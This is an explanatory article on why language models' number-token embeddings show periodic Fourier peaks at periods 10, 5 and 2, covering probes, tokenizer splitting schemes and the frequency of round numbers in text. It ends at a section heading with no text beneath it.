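# Why tokenization and pretraining data produce periodic number features in language models

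## What is periodic about the numbers inside a language model?

Periodic number features are regular, wave-like patterns in the vectors that language models use to represent whole numbers. Many coordinates of these vectors rise and fall with a period of 10, 5 or 2 as the number increases. The vector for 347 therefore shares something with the vectors for 357 and 367 that it does not share with the vector for 348. The patterns appear during training without anyone designing them, in models built in very different ways. Since 2023, researchers have been mapping them and trying to work out where they come from.

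### Tokens, vectors and layers

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to each possible continuation. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Most tokens are words or parts of words, but some, called number tokens, are whole written numbers or chunks of them. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, has a token for every integer from 0 to 999, while other vocabularies stop at a different number or hold only single digits.

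The network receives only a token's index in the vocabulary. The token "347" might be entry 20,000 and "357" entry 31,000, and those indices don't indicate that both numbers end in 7. The model first looks up the token's embedding, a learned vector that typically has a thousand or more coordinates. A stack of layers then revises this vector. In a Transformer, the design behind most current models, each layer adds to the vector the output of an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small network called an MLP, which works on one position at a time. The vector at any stage is called a hidden state. The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the last hidden state.

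Training starts from random embeddings. The training program runs through billions of tokens of text, compares the model's prediction at each point with the token that follows, and slightly shifts every parameter, including the embeddings, to make that token more probable. If the vectors for 347 and 357 end up related, these small shifts produced the relation.

### Testing for the last digit

The last digit of n is its residue modulo 10, written n mod 10, which is the remainder after dividing n by 10. Similarly, n mod 2 distinguishes even numbers from odd ones. To find out whether embeddings encode a residue, researchers train a linear probe, a classifier that computes one weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates for each residue class and picks the class with the largest sum. They have to test the probe on numbers it did not train on, because a linear classifier with a thousand coordinates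 can fit almost any labelling of a thousand training numbers, even a random one.

Raw accuracy is awkward to compare across moduli, because blind guessing gets half of the odd-or-even questions right but only a tenth of the last digits. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, therefore report Cohen's kappa, which for T equally common classes is

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

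Guessing scores 0, a perfect probe scores 100%, and a probe that does worse than guessing scores below 0. A probe with 55% accuracy scores 10% on odd versus even and 50% on the last digit.

### A Fourier transform over the number tokens

The other main tool is the discrete Fourier transform, which splits a sequence of values into waves and needs no classifier. Engineers mostly apply it to signals that vary over time, but here the values vary with the number instead of with time.

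Start with the embeddings of 0 to N − 1 in numerical order. Take one coordinate and follow it down the list, which gives a sequence of N values. Multiply that sequence by a wave that completes k cycles over the whole list, and add up the products. If the coordinate rises and falls in step with the wave, the products accumulate, and if it doesn't they mostly cancel. Do this for every k and every coordinate. With e(n) for the embedding of n, and the sum running over n from 0 to N − 1, the result is

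F(k) = (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · exp(−2πi·kn/N)

The complex exponential tests for a cosine and a sine at once, so a wave's starting point in its cycle doesn't matter. F(k) is a vector with one entry per coordinate, and the sum of the entries' squared magnitudes is the total power at frequency k/N, or period N/k. A Fourier peak is a frequency at which the power is much higher than at neighbouring frequencies.

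Suppose a single coordinate is 1 for the multiples of 10 among the numbers 0 to 19 (0 and 10) and 0 for the rest. A wave that completes an odd number of cycles over these twenty numbers has opposite values at 0 and 10, so the two contributions cancel, while a wave with an even number of cycles has equal values there and the contributions add. The table compares the resulting power with that of a smooth cosine of period 10 and that of a coordinate that rises steadily from 0 to 19.

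| Cycles k | Period 20/k | Marks multiples of 10 | Cosine of period 10 | Steady climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 204.3 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 5 | 52.4 |
| 3 | 6.67 | 0 | 0 | 24.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 14.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 3.33 | 0.2 | 0 | 7.6 |
| 7 | 2.86 | 0 | 0 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 5.5 |
| 9 | 2.22 | 0 | 0 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 5.0 |

(The values for k = 11 to 19 mirror those for 9 to 1, and k = 0 only measures the average.)

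A coordinate that is 1 at multiples of 10 and 0 elsewhere has five equal peaks in its Fourier spectrum, at period 10 and its harmonics 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2, because it takes all five waves together to form sharp spikes. Peaks at 10, 5 and 2 therefore don't prove that the embeddings contain three separate patterns, since one coordinate that repeats every ten numbers can produce all of them.

The steady climb has ten times as much power at period 10 as the cosine, but it has no peak there because its power falls steadily from one frequency to the next. Actual number embeddings contain similar slow trends that follow the size of the number, so the definition of a peak compares the power at a frequency with the power at neighbouring frequencies.

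### The first observations

Teplica (2023), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Counting in Distil-GPT2*, studied a six-layer model that has single tokens for the numbers 0 to 361 when a space comes before them. The individual embedding coordinates were not interpretable, so Teplica used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first ten components all had a period-10 pattern on top of much slower variation. Much of the fast variation consisted of spikes at multiples of 10, like the marking coordinate above, though one component mostly oscillated with period 2 and another with period 5. Teplica identified these patterns in the embeddings by eye, from plots, but applied Fourier transforms to single neurons deeper in the network and found many with period 10 and several with periods of 2, 2.5 and 5.

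A few months later, in *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) trained a linear probe to predict n mod 10 from the output of the first MLP in Pythia-1.4B, another small open model. They trained it only on number tokens, but it also gave the right position, modulo 10, for 94 of 102 other tokens that belong to a sequence, such as months, days of the week and number words.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) made the Fourier transform over number embeddings a standard measurement in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They applied it to the vectors for 0 to 520 in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2-XL and found that the components at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 were far larger than the rest. All four periods belong to the harmonic series of 10. A coordinate that marks multiples of 10 would produce an equally strong component at period 10/3, which is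 not on their list, so such coordinates cannot explain the whole pattern. The embeddings of other pretrained models had similar spectra, which suggests that the peaks did not come from the extra training on addition problems that their GPT-2-XL had received.

How far does this extend? Fu and colleagues looked for the peaks in a much wider range of systems and found them at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every one:

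- the Transformers GPT-2, GPT-OSS, Llama 3, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3;
- Mamba, Falcon-Mamba, xLSTM and Kimi-Linear, which replace most or all of the Transformer's attention with some form of running memory (recurrent and state-space models belong here);
- GloVe and FastText, two older methods that assign one fixed vector to each word and have no stack of layers at all.

They also trained their own models of about 300 million parameters on the same ten billion tokens. A Transformer, two recent recurrent designs (Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2) and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network common before Transformers, all developed the same peaks, so the peaks do not depend on attention or a very large model.

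At least one model outside that list is an exception. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) found wave-like embeddings in most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models they examined, but those of OLMo 2 32B bore little resemblance to the pattern. That model still got only 0.05% of additions wrong, fewer than any of the smaller OLMo models.

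Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared eight models from the same three families and found that all eight had the same 63 strongest frequencies. Randomly chosen word pieces showed no such agreement. Only five distinct frequencies are harmonics of period 10, so the models agree on much more than the last digit. The figure of 63 should be read with care, though, because the researchers picked it as the largest number for which the agreement was perfect. They also left out models above 30 billion parameters because they lacked the hardware, so the comparison did not include the one known exception.

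### Three things to explain

We need to explain why the spectrum has peaks, why a linear probe can read off the last digit, and why the digits lie in a circle. One answer might explain all three, but we shouldn't assume that at the start.

The last digit is readable in finished models. Fu and colleagues trained linear probes on the embeddings of eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, and kappa for n mod 10 was at least 99.4% for all eight. For n mod 7 it was near or below chance for every model except DeepSeek-V3, so the probes were not powerful enough to extract every residue. The same researchers also prove that the peaks alone do not guarantee readable digits.

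"Circular" is a stronger claim than "readable". It means that some two-dimensional projection of the vectors places the ten digits around a ring in order, with 9 next to 0. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) describes the same shape for the months of the year, with December beside January. Digits can be perfectly readable without forming a ring. For example, embeddings could have ten coordinates, one for each last digit, with a 1 in the coordinate for the number's last digit and 0 in the others. The spectrum would have all five peaks and a linear probe would never make a mistake, but the digits would have no order and form no ring, because numbers ending in 3 would be exactly as far from those ending in 4 as from those ending in 8.

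This makes some of the evidence for circles weaker than it looks. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) trained circular probes on hidden states. These probes are linear maps into the plane that aim to send a digit t to the point (cos 2πt/10, sin 2πt/10), so that the digit can be read from the angle. For numbers up to 2,000, the probes recovered every digit of a held-out number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, while probes for most other bases stayed below about 20%. This is strong evidence for base 10, but it does not show that the model itself arranges digits in a circle, because a linear map could place the ten unordered groups of the imaginary example around a ring just as well.

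*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gives better evidence that the model represents numbers on circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the hidden states of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, with what they call a generalized helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They then substituted the fitted vector for the real one while the model was doing addition, and measured how much this raised the model's score for the correct answer. Inserting the real hidden state raised the score by 8.34, the nine-term helix by 7.21, and nine principal components by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. If the model only sorted numbers into unordered groups, the periods 10/3 and 2.5 would be needed as much as the others. The helix does well without them, which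 suggests that the circles are real. However, the helix fitted much better after the first layer than on the embeddings, where the peaks appeared, so the evidence for circles is strongest one layer past the embeddings.

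## How does the tokenizer decide which numbers get their own vector?

All the patterns described so far appear across number tokens, so they depend on which numbers are tokens. Developers set this before training the model, when they build the tokenizer's vocabulary from a sample of text. Llama 3 has vectors for all thousand integers from 0 to 999, GPT-2 for 819 of them, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 for only ten.

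### Merging frequent pairs

Most current tokenizers build their vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes. The procedure starts with single characters as the only tokens. It counts how often each pair of adjacent tokens occurs in a sample of text, adds the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and replaces the pair with that token throughout the sample. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose in advance.

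Suppose the sample consists of 100 six times, 200 three times and 201 twice. The pair "0", "0" occurs nine times, more than any other, so "00" becomes the first new token. The most common pair is then "1", "00", which occurs six times, so "100" becomes the next token, followed by "200". If the vocabulary is now full, 201 gets no token of its own and stays in three pieces, although it is nearly as common as 200.

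To split new text, the tokenizer applies the merges in the order it learned them. With this small vocabulary, 2001 becomes 200 and 1, while 1200 becomes 1 and 200. The tokenizer splits these four-digit numbers in different places because its merges are based on how often strings occur, not on place value.

GPT-2's tokenizer separates digits from letters and punctuation, but the merging procedure determines which numbers get a token. GPT-3 inherited these number tokens. When Singh and Strouse mapped the three-digit strings in GPT-3's vocabulary, they found that a number such as 710 can have a token while its neighbour 711 has none. The gaps follow no clear rule, except that nearly all multiples of 10 have a token. The vocabulary therefore has a trace of period 10 before any model is trained on it, presumably because round numbers are common in text. Some longer numbers also have tokens, and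 *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (2024) lists the years from 1930 to 2020 and the number 10000 among them.

### Three different counts for GPT-2

Published figures for GPT-2 seem to contradict each other. Teplica reports that single-token numbers run without a gap from 0 to 361, Zhou and colleagues report that 520 is the largest single-token number, and Fu and colleagues count 819 single-token numbers below 1000.

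Part of the difference comes from spaces. GPT-2's tokenizer attaches a space to the token after it, so "362" at the start of a line and " 362" in the middle of a sentence are different strings, and the merging procedure counted them separately. Teplica's run of numbers with a leading space ends at 361 because " 362" splits into " 36" and "2". The figure of 520 fits the numbers without a leading space.

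But 520 can't be the largest single-token number if the vocabulary also contains 10000. Most likely, the unbroken run of single-token numbers starting at 0 ends there. That run would account for 521 of the 819 tokens, and the other 298 would be scattered among the 479 numbers from 521 to 999.

Unbroken runs of numbers matter for the Fourier transform because it treats the list of embeddings as evenly spaced. If 521 is missing and 522 takes its place, every later number is misaligned with a wave of period 10, and more gaps make the misalignment worse. A linear probe doesn't have this problem because each number has its own label, regardless of its position in the list.

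### Chunks of three and single digits

Most newer tokenizers split numbers by a fixed rule before any merging. GPT-4's tokenizer starts a new piece after every three digits, counting from the left, and merges only within a piece. There are 1,110 strings of one, two or three digits, including those that start with a zero, such as 007, and GPT-4's vocabulary has room for all of them.

The rule alone does not guarantee that each group of digits gets its own vector. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026), a study of fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers, gives the example of 12345. The rule cuts it into 123 and 45, but if the vocabulary lacks "123", the result is 1, 23 and 45. DeepSeek-V3, like Llama 3, has all thousand integers from 0 to 999, as Fu and colleagues report, while Falcon-Mamba-7B has 999 of them and Mamba-2.8B only 877.

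Other developers split every number into single digits. The table shows how each scheme splits three consecutive numbers, with dots between the tokens. GPT-2's splits come from *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* (2024).

| Scheme | Models | 2249 | 2250 | 2251 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned merges | GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-J, Claude 2.1, the first OLMo | 2·249 | 22·50 | 225·1 |
| Threes from the left | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS, Llama 3 | 224·9 | 225·0 | 225·1 |
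| Threes from the right | Arcee Trinity | 2·249 | 2·250 | 2·251 |
| Single digits | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral 7B, Phi-3, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 | 2·2·4·9 | 2·2·5·0 | 2·2·5·1 |

Singh and Strouse, along with Altıntaş and colleagues, report which scheme most of these models use. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) adds GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open models, and notes that Llama changed from single-digit to three-digit tokens. A result about one version of Llama may therefore not hold for another.

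Readers often have to look up how a model splits numbers. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) reviewed 120 recent conference papers on numerical reasoning and found that only 11 mentioned how their models did this. Another 83 compared models with whole-number tokens to models with single-digit tokens without pointing out the difference.

Singh and Strouse suspect that tokenizers use groups of three digits for compression. Each number takes up fewer tokens, so the model can process more numerical text with the same amount of computation.

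### Counting from the left or from the right

The direction of chunking determines which digits share a token. Chunking 12345 from the left gives 123 and 45, while chunking it from the right gives 12 and 345.

When the tokenizer splits a number into chunks from the left, a token's value depends on how many digits follow it. The token "123" stands for 123 tens in 1234, 123 hundreds in 12345 and 123 thousands in 123456. The model uses the same vector for "123" in all of these cases and for the plain number 123.

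Leftover pieces cause a similar overlap. *Benford's Curse* (2025) shows a tokenizer of this kind splitting 2718281.828459045 into 271, 828 and 1 before the decimal point and 828, 459 and 045 after it. The 1 before the decimal point is the same token as the number one. The "045" is a different token from "45", so the model has to learn a separate vector for it.

When a number is split into chunks from the right, the last token always counts ones, the one before it thousands, and so on. Singh and Strouse tested how much this helps GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 add numbers with seven to nine digits. They forced chunks from the right by inserting commas, so that 8302080 became 8,302,080. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well for GPT-3.5. Separators at the left-aligned positions did not, so neither the commas themselves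 nor the additional tokens explain the gain.

GPT-3.5 was right only 8.25% of the time when the answer had one digit more than the numbers being added, as in 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. Chunked from the left, this sum becomes 830·208·0 + 352·945·6 = 118·315·36, and the chunks of the answer no longer line up with those of the numbers being added. On these problems, the model nearly always got the first three digits right and the fourth one wrong.

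At least one recent model family splits numbers into chunks from the right because of this result. In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) describe models of up to 400 billion parameters whose tokenizer turns 1234567 into 1, 234 and 567. Their first version of the tokenizer took minutes to process some documents with very long strings of digits, so they changed it to first cut such strings into runs of at most 510 digits. The scheme also turns 1005 into 1 and 005, so "005" and "5" are separate tokens with the same numerical value.

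### A number token hides its spelling

Cacioli (2026) reports in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* that "9" is entry 24 in Llama 3's vocabulary and "10" is entry 605. Tokens enter the vocabulary roughly in order of frequency, so the entry numbers carry a little meaning, but the network only uses them to look up vectors.

Suppose someone shuffled the vocabulary's indices before training, so that every "347" in the corpus carried the index that used to belong to "912", and so on. Since the embeddings start out random, training would go the same way apart from the new labels. So neither the index nor the three characters it stands for can make the vectors for 347 and 357 similar. If these vectors end up sharing a component for the final 7, the cause must be how often each token occurs and what occurs around it.

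The training loss also ignores how numbers are spelled. Suppose the text continues with 357 and the model has put most of its probability on 347. The loss, which measures the error in a prediction, depends only on the probability the model gave to "357", so it is no lower because 347 has two of the right digits. Baeumel and colleagues compare this with a tokenizer that splits numbers into digits. The model then makes three separate choices among ten digits, each with its own loss, and it can already see the 3 and the 5 when it predicts the 7. With whole-number tokens, it has to predict all three digits in one step. They report that three-digit numbers such as 347 are single tokens in Llama 3, Pythia and OLMo 2, and three tokens in Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2.

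The model does get some information about spelling from the text. GPT-2 splits 362 into " 36" and "2" after a space but, if the reading of 520 above is right, keeps it as one token at the start of a line. Both forms appear in similar contexts, so the model could learn that they belong together. It would still have to learn this from how the tokens are used, separately for each number.

FastText is an exception because it learns vectors for short strings of characters as well as for whole words, and adds them together to get the vector for a word. Two numbers that end in the same digits, such as 247 and 347, can therefore share part of their vectors from the start, regardless of the contexts they appear in. This makes the Fourier peaks in FastText weaker evidence about the effects of text than the peaks in GloVe, which treats each number as an indivisible word.

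### Ten vectors are too few for a period of ten

A tokenizer that splits numbers into digits gives the model only ten number embeddings, e(0) to e(9). These embeddings can't show a pattern with period 10, because that would require comparing e(n) with e(n + 10), and no number above 9 has its own embedding.

Running a Fourier transform on the ten vectors can't show whether they are periodic. With N = 10, the available periods are 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2, which are the harmonic series of 10. Any differences among the ten vectors have to show up at these periods, even if the vectors are random. A coordinate that climbs steadily from 0 to 9 has a power of 26.2 at period 10 and 7.2 at period 5, although nothing in it repeats. A peak at period 10 is evidence of periodicity only if it stands out from the neighbouring periods, which are about 9.9 and 10.1 for a thousand numbers but aren't available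 for ten.

The probe for the last digit fails for a similar reason. Each of the ten classes has a single member, so holding out a number for testing leaves the probe with no training example of that number's class. With ten vectors, only the circular shape still makes sense, since the digits could lie in a ring with 9 next to 0.

Periodic patterns can still appear in the hidden states of such a model after its layers have combined the digits of a number. This affects how to interpret Levy and Geva's circular probes, which recovered all the digits of a number about equally often in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. It is not very surprising that a probe can find the last digit in Mistral 7B, which receives that digit as a separate token. Llama 3 8B receives 347 as a single token, so it had to learn from its training text that the number ends in 7.

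## Can the uneven frequency of numbers produce the peaks by itself?

The simplest explanation of the Fourier peaks relies only on how often each number token occurs, not on the surrounding text. People write round numbers more often than others, so number token counts, listed in numerical order, rise and fall with a period of 10. A model has to learn how common each token is to predict text, and this could give its embeddings the same period.

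### How strongly people prefer round numbers

Linguists documented the preference for round numbers long before language models. Dehaene and Mehler (1992), in *Cross-Linguistic Regularities in the Frequency of Number Words*, compared seven languages and found that frequency falls as numbers get larger, with local increases at 10, 12, 15, 20, 50 and 100. Jansen and Pollmann (2001), in *On Round Numbers*, found that a number's frequency depends on both its size and its roundness in Dutch, English, German and French.

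Round numbers occur far more often than their neighbors. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, extracted 1.7 million numbers from the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words. The number 100 occurs 14,819 times, while 99 occurs 881 times and 101 occurs 429 times. The number 1,000 occurs 6,975 times and 1,001 occurs 54 times. *Rounding and magnitude*, an analysis of the same corpus and an American one, also reports that the preference for round numbers is stronger among larger numbers. The gap also widens on the web. Dorogovtsev, Mendes and Oliveira, in *Frequency of occurrence of numbers in the World Wide Web*, used a search engine in December 2004 and found that the number of pages containing n falls roughly as 1/n^0.5 for powers of ten, but as 1/n^1.3 for numbers that don't end in 0.

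To predict a spectrum, we need to know how much each kind of roundness contributes. *The compositional nature of number concepts* (Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2025) estimates this for the number words from 1 to 99 in Google Books, in six languages. Frequency falls roughly as 1/n². On top of this, divisibility by 10 adds 0.65 to the base-10 logarithm of a number's frequency in English, divisibility by 5 adds 0.47, by 3 0.13 and by 2 0.12. Divisibility by 7 makes no difference.

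A multiple of 10 is also divisible by 5 and 2, so it gains 1.24 in total. That makes it about 17 times as common as a number of similar size that isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, while a number that ends in 5 is about three times as common. The paper's running text gives somewhat different weights (1.13 for 10 and 0.40 for 5), so the exact factors are uncertain. Numbers written in digits, which matter more for number tokens, have almost the same profile as number words, with a correlation of 0.97.

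Much of the preference comes from rounding. Pajot and colleagues found that numbers ending in 0 or 5 are about 1.5 times as common, relative to other numbers, after "about" as after "exactly". They also found that numbers ending in 1 are rarer than those ending in 2 in all six languages. They attribute this to people often replacing a number like 41 with 40, which raises the count for 40 and lowers the count for 41.

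### From the last digit to the spectrum

Suppose the logarithm of a number's frequency is a slow decline plus a part f that depends only on the last digit d. In a list of N numbers, where N is a multiple of 10, this second part only has power at period 10 and its harmonics (apart from k = 0). At period 10/h, for h from 1 to 5, the power is N/100 times the square of the size of

G(h) = Σ f(d) · exp(−2πi·hd/10)

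where d runs from 0 to 9.

An extra weight a on multiples of 10 gives five equal peaks, as the coordinate that marked multiples of 10 did, with G(h) = a.

Suppose numbers ending in 5 also get an extra weight b. A wave of period 5 or 2.5 completes a whole number of cycles between 0 and 5, so the two weights add up to a + b. Waves of period 10, 10/3 and 2 are half a cycle off at 5, so their value there is the opposite of their value at 0, which leaves a − b.

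Finally, if every even digit gets a bonus c, a wave of period 2 gains 5c, because it has the same value at all five even digits. For the other four periods, the contributions of the even digits cancel.

The table shows the result for a = 1, b = 0.4 and c = 0.05. Power is the square of G, without the factor N/100. The last column uses the English weights that Pajot and colleagues list, which correspond to a = 1.12, b = 0.47 and c = 0.12.

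| Period | G | Example value | Example power | Power with the English weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | a − b | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 5 | a + b | 1.40 | 1.96 | 2.53 |
| 10/3 | a − b | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 2.5 | a + b | 1.40 | 1.96 | 2.53 |
| 2 | a − b + 5c | 0.85 | 0.72 | 1.56 |

Because of the factor N/100, even the weakest of these peaks would stand out in a list of a thousand numbers. In the example, the power at period 10 would be 3.6, while a 1/n² decline contributes only about 0.1 at that frequency and the neighbouring ones.

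Zhou and colleagues list periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 for GPT-2-XL. The last-digit profile explains 2.5 and 5, and the bonus for even digits helps to explain 2. But the profile gives periods 10 and 10/3 exactly the same power, whatever the values of a, b and c, so it can't explain why the list includes 10 but not 10/3.

A steady decline in weight within each decade would favour period 10. Suppose each last digit's weight is s lower than the previous one's, with a jump back up at the next multiple of 10. This sawtooth adds a term of size 16.2s at period 10 but only 6.2s at period 10/3. With s = 0.05 in the example above, the powers at these periods become 1.31 and 0.76.

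However, text probably doesn't contain such a sawtooth. The ordinary decline in frequency with magnitude doesn't jump back up at the next multiple of 10, so it creates no peak. And since numbers ending in 1 are rarer than those ending in 2, the weights don't fall steadily after each multiple of 10. In the example without the sawtooth, reducing the weight of numbers ending in 1 by 0.1 lowers the power at period 10 from 0.36 to 0.27 and raises the power at 10/3 to 0.41. Frequency alone would make the peak at 10/3 about as strong as the one at 10, or stronger. If the peak at 10/3 is much weaker in embeddings, as the list for GPT-2-XL suggests, something else must be adding to the power at period 10.

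Two other details of the profile are uncertain because Pajot and colleagues stopped at 99, whereas most number tokens in Llama 3 have three digits. The first is the size of b. Woodin and colleagues fitted the frequencies of all numbers up to a million and found that being a multiple of 10 makes a number about 12 times as common, but being a multiple of 5 adds only about 6%. (Especially round numbers such as 25, 75 and 500 are more common still.) If b is close to zero for most three-digit numbers, the peaks at 5 and 2.5 exceed the others by much less.

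The other is the preference for multiples of 3. If this preference continued up to 999, the frequency list would have a peak at period 3, about a third as strong as the one at period 10. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues list such a peak. Perhaps the preference fades for larger numbers, because people have more uses for 12, 24 and 36 than for 372.

### The spectrum of a frequency list

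Fu and colleagues tested the frequency explanation without using a language model. They counted how often each number token from 0 to 999 occurs in their training corpus and applied the Fourier transform to the counts. The result had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, much like the embeddings of trained models. But a linear probe given only these counts could not predict a number's residue for any modulus they tried.

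Their counts differ slightly from a linguist's because they counted Llama 3's tokens. The tokenizer splits a year such as 1994 into "199" and "4", so every mention of the 1990s adds to the count for "199", which is not a round number. Years are common enough to affect the counts noticeably. In the British National Corpus, the ten numbers that most exceed the frequency expected from their size and roundness all lie between 1984 and 1993. Dorogovtsev and colleagues list other numbers that are unusually common on the web, including product names such as 747, toll-free telephone prefixes such as 866 and 877, and numbers with strong associations such as 666.

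Such exceptions should not hide the peaks. A single unusually common number adds the same power at every frequency, so it doesn't create a peak. The preference for round numbers, however, repeats a hundred times between 0 and 999, and these repetitions add up at the same few periods.

The same researchers found that their trained LSTM had a spectrum very close to that of the frequency list. Its last-digit probe also performed at chance. They conclude that the LSTM's number embeddings hold little more than frequency. The LSTM's peaks were even larger than those of the Transformer they trained on the same text.

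### Training on random numbers

A resemblance between two spectra doesn't show that one causes the other. To test for a causal link, Fu and colleagues ran an experiment they call Unigram Replace, in which they replaced every number token in the training text with a random draw from the overall distribution of number tokens. A recipe for 4 people that needs 250 grams of flour might become a recipe for 30 people that needs 2 grams. Each number is as common as before, but the surrounding words and other numbers no longer help predict which number will appear.

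A Transformer trained on the text with random numbers had embeddings with nearly the same Fourier spectrum as those of an identical model trained on the original text, including the peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. But linear probes performed only at chance after training on random numbers, compared with a kappa of 96.1% for odd versus even, 63.5% for n mod 5 and 85.4% for the last digit after training on the original text.

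The model that had seen the original text also learned much faster when both models were trained further on additions of six-digit and nine-digit numbers. Both models had the peaks, so the peaks alone don't explain this advantage. But the two training texts also differed in what else a model could learn about numbers, so the experiment doesn't show that the readable digits account for the whole advantage.

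Unigram Replace is the best evidence for the frequency explanation because it removes every other signal about the numbers and the peaks remain. This proves that uneven frequencies are enough to produce peaks, but they may not be the only source in ordinary training, where the other signals are present. To test whether they are, researchers could make all numbers equally common while leaving their typical contexts as intact as possible. None of the alterations that Fu and colleagues made to the text does this.

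### How frequency gets into a vector

How does a single quantity like frequency get into a vector with many coordinates? What follows is a derivation, not an experimental result.

The models that Fu and colleagues trained use each token's embedding both to represent the token in the input and to score it as a possible next token. The score of a number n is the dot product of its embedding e(n) and the last hidden state h, and the model's probability for n is proportional to exp(e(n)·h).

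In the Unigram Replace text, the context can tell the model that a number is coming, but not which one. The best prediction therefore divides the probability among the numbers according to their overall frequencies p(n). For any two numbers n and m, and in every context where a number may follow, this requires

(e(n) − e(m)) · h = ln p(n) − ln p(m)

If 350 is ten times as common as 347, for example, its score has to be higher by ln 10, or about 2.3, in all of these contexts. Since the right-hand side is always the same, the difference between the two embeddings has to lie along something that the hidden states have in common. The simplest solution is a fixed direction u, with u·h = 1 in all of these contexts, and

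e(n) = g + ln p(n) · u + r(n)

Here g is the same for all numbers, and r(n) is what remains of the random starting vector in directions that don't affect the predictions.

Gradient descent moves the embeddings towards this solution. When n is the next token, the update shifts e(n) towards the current hidden state. When another token comes next, the update shifts e(n) away from the hidden state, in proportion to the probability the model gave n. Common numbers therefore move further along the direction that the hidden states share. The movement stops when the model's probabilities match the frequencies, because the shifts then cancel on average.

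In the Fourier transform, g disappears at every frequency except zero, and the random remainder r(n) contributes about equally at all frequencies. The peaks therefore come from the middle term and have the same periods as the peaks of ln p(n). This is how a model's embeddings can have a clear periodic pattern even though the pattern lies along a single direction.

Contexts also differ in ordinary text, which adds further components to the embeddings. But the model still has to learn that 350 is more common than 347 overall, so the frequency direction should remain. In principle, one could subtract this direction from a trained model's embeddings and see which peaks are left.

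In models with separate input and output vectors, the argument covers only the output vectors. Frequency can still affect the input vectors, because training updates the vector of a common number more often and can move it further from its random start. However, these changes don't necessarily lie along one direction.

### What frequency leaves unexplained

Some peaks appear even where frequency should have little direct effect. Fu and colleagues also built embeddings with PPMI, an older method based on how much more often two words occur together than their separate frequencies would predict. This calculation divides out how common each number is, yet the embeddings still had clear peaks. Frequency can still affect the embeddings indirectly, since rare numbers have fewer and noisier co-occurrence counts, but the more natural explanation is that the contexts of numbers are periodic as well.

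A comparison between models also suggests that frequency doesn't fully explain the peaks. Štefánik and colleagues tested whether number embeddings that are similar to each other in one model are also similar in another, and did the same for a random sample of 1,000 word pieces. Word pieces also differ in how common they are, so a shared frequency direction should produce some match between models there too, but the match was consistently closer for numbers.

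Their finding that eight models share the same 63 strongest frequencies is easier to reconcile with the explanation based on how often numbers appear in text. People prefer multiples of 100 even more than other multiples of 10. This extra weight creates small peaks at period 100 and all its harmonics, for a total of 50 distinct frequencies. Numbers also become gradually less common as they get larger, which adds power at the lowest frequencies. Models trained on similar text would share all these peaks and the added low-frequency power, although this is only a possible explanation for the 63 shared frequencies.

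Frequency alone cannot produce the circular shape. It places the numbers along a line, from rare to common, and the digits need a second dimension to form a ring.

*FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes building Fourier features directly into number embeddings, states that ordinary number embeddings mainly reflect frequency and not numerical properties. This may hold for the LSTM, but it's too strong for the pretrained models in which a linear probe reads the last digit almost perfectly. Numbers ending in 3 and numbers ending in 7 are about equally common, so frequency can't separate them.

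A number's frequency doesn't reliably identify even the multiples of 10. With the English weights of Pajot and colleagues, 80 should be almost as common as 19, because its roundness makes up for its size. A probe given only their frequencies would have little chance of identifying which one ends in 0.

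## Does a Fourier peak mean that the last digit can be read off?

No, because the list of number frequencies has clear peaks at periods 10, 5 and 2, but a linear probe can't read the last digit from it. Fu and colleagues explain this with a theorem about how embeddings cluster by last digit. One half of the theorem is too strong as stated and the other half needs a slightly different example, but their answer holds.

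### Scatter between groups and within them

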